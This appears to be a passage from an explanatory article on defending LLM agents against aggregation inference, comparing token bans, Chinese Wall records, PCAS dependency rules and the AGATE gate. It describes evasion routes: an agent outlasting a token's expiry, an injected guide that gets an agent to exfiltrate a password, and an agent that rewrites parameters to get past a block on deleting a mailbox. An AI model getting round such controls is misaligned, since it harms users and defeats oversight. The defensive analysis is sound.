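The program found that the policy forbids nine of them and that no permitted pair combines access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. This check is useful for detecting leaks that need two capabilities, one to read the secret and another to send it.

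The complaint example has three parts. Eleven capabilities make

11 × 10 × 9 / 6 = 165 triples,

and the analysis doesn't classify these. A computer could list all 165 immediately, but somebody would have to judge what each one might reveal, and the answer may depend on gossip about Leeds.

AgentCap also can't ban the combination of all three while allowing any two. Its policy language accepts a rule with three groups, but the compiler turns it into separate bans on each pair. An assistant that had read the calendar then couldn't look up travel bookings or the directory, so it couldn't arrange a business trip around someone's meetings. The developer has to either block a lot of ordinary work or leave the inference possible.

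### When the token has expired but the data remains

Letting a token expire, like revoking it, doesn't erase what an agent has already read. If a calendar token lasted 30 seconds, like AgentCap's payment token, the assistant could fetch the 12 names and request a travel token 31 seconds later. By then the calendar token would have expired, but the names would still be in the model's context, which is the text it receives each time it runs.

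The agent can get around the ban by waiting for a token to expire if only valid tokens count as "held", but not if every token issued during the session counts. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't specify which rule AgentCap uses, and they leave tracking through memory and across sessions to future work.

The next table compares three ways of keeping count. The last keeps a permanent record of what each user has received through any agent.

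| Where the calendar data remains | Valid tokens only | All tokens issued in the session | Permanent record for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's context | ban lapses | ban applies | ban applies |
| In a message to another agent in the session | ban lapses | ban applies if it covers all the agents together | ban applies |
| In the agent's memory, for use next week | ban lapses | ban lapses | ban applies |
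| With a colleague who asked separately | ban lapses | ban lapses | ban lapses |

Permanent records have a precedent in a rule from financial firms, which David Brewer and Michael Nash formalized in 1989 as the Chinese Wall model. A consultant may read any one bank's files, but afterwards may not read a competing bank's. Access therefore depends on what the consultant has already read, and returning the first bank's files doesn't restore access to its competitors' files.

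This suits consultants with a few clients better than an assistant that a manager uses every day. Once the manager had seen any two of the three kinds of record, the ban would permanently block the third. The company could relax the ban if it could make the agent forget, but Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that can delete or revoke data after an agent has written it to memory. Even if the agent's memory were cleared, the manager could still remember the records.

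Researchers have also tested very little of this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions. FragBench, a benchmark for such threats, appeared in May.

### Tracing what an answer depends on

Tracking the data itself can close some of the gaps that a ban on tokens leaves. According to Tallam, PCAS, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, records an agent's work as a dependency graph, which shows which tool calls, results and messages led to which others. An enforcement point checks each action against rules derived from Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from stated facts. A rule for the complaint example could look like this:

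```
blocked(Message) :-
    depends_on(Message, calendar),
    depends_on(Message, travel),
    depends_on(Message, directory).
```

The rule blocks a message only if the message depends on all three kinds of record, so the assistant could still combine any two. The rule would still apply after the calendar token expired, because the message would still depend on the calendar data. For the rule to work across sessions, the system would have to keep the graph and connect it to whatever the assistant had saved in memory.

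Tallam reports that PCAS raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations when the enforcement point applied the rules, so the remaining 7% may be tasks that failed in some other way. These figures measure whether agents followed existing rules. Tallam credits PCAS with checking each retrieval of data and tracing a whole job, but not with solving aggregation inference. Someone would still have to think of the rule about calendars, travel and the directory before PCAS could enforce it.

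In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco are more optimistic about information-flow control. They conclude that it is the only mechanism among those they cover that addresses both leaks from combined answers and inference across sessions, and they recommend it to a builder who can adopt just one advanced mechanism. That is reasonable advice for data already labelled sensitive. But under the usual rule for combining labels, the manager can read the conclusion because he or she may read all three sources. The system needs an extra rule that makes the combination more restricted than its parts.

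*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the material an agent reads, then looks for the same pieces in what the agent is about to send. The gate also checks separately whether anyone has authorised the action, and it uses no language model to decide.

In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to read a "checksum" from a file and put it in an internet address record. The value is actually a password, and the owner of that address can read it there. When the researchers tested this on two platforms without AGATE, the agent copied the password on both. AGATE works well in this kind of case because the password appears unchanged in the outgoing request, so AGATE could match it to the file.

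In a test scenario about permanently deleting a simulated mailbox, AGATE blocked the agent's first request but allowed a later one after the agent rewrote the parameters. AGATE also denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work also copies text from one place to another. AGATE is designed to decode text that an agent has disguised in a common format, but the tests did not cover this.

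Text matching is poorly suited to detecting aggregation inference. AGATE might match the complainant's name in the assistant's answer to the directory, where managers are allowed to read it. But the answer also reveals that this person made the complaint, and no source contains text that AGATE could match to that fact.

If an agent tries to write directly to a protected memory file, AGATE's gate saves a draft for an operator to approve. This helps prevent an attacker from planting forged instructions in the agent's memory. But an operator would have no reason to reject a note that 12 people were out on Tuesday afternoon.

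Zhang and colleagues also describe a stronger goal, which they call decomposition invariance. The gate would reach the same verdict however an agent divided up a job, as long as the policy and the protected outcome stayed the same. A gate with this property would treat three separate questions about Leeds like one request for the complainant's name. They present this property as a research aim, and their experiments don't establish it.

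### Preventing the inference, the disclosure or the use

A company that wants to protect the complainant could try to stop anyone from working out the name, stop the assistant from passing it on, or stop the manager from acting on it. The available guarantees differ greatly among these three goals.

Once a model or a person has all the pieces, no outside control can stop them from drawing the conclusion. A system can guarantee only that it won't supply a complete combination from a list, which doesn't cover combinations missing from the list or pieces the recipient already knows. If the manager had seen the complainant on the train, the directory alone might have been enough. Differential privacy is the main exception, because it limits what the answers reveal about one person's record regardless of what else the recipient knows. But it applies to statistics, not the names and dates an assistant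 usually handles, and it limits the leak without eliminating it.

Disclosure is easier to control when the agent is allowed to know something that its user is not. Suppose the assistant needs all three kinds of record to plan staff cover. An enforcement point can block any message to the manager that depends on all three, even if the model has worked out the name. This can be a firm guarantee for a listed combination if every message passes through the check and the system tracks dependencies correctly. The check also blocks harmless answers based on the same records, such as a finished staff rota, unless someone approves their release.

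The check should depend on which records a message draws on, not on what those records contain. If the assistant refused only when a single candidate remained, the manager could infer from the refusal that the search had worked. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim removed the same leak from query auditing in the same way.

Even a perfect check on combined messages fails if the manager asks for the three lists in separate conversations and compares them by hand, because managers are allowed to see each list. To stop this, the system has to track what the manager has received, as in the last column of the earlier table, as well as any records the manager opened without the assistant. The company could instead give managers less access, for example by showing trips only to the person who approves them. That prevents the inference for most managers, but it also removes access that some of them used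 for good reasons.

Use is the easiest of the three to control when it is an action in the company's software. While the complaint is open, the personnel system could require independent approval for any dismissal, transfer or poor performance rating in the purchasing team. An enforcement point can guarantee this if all such changes go through it, without anyone having to work out what the manager knows. The rule can't stop the manager from leaving the complainant out of meetings or telling someone else who complained.
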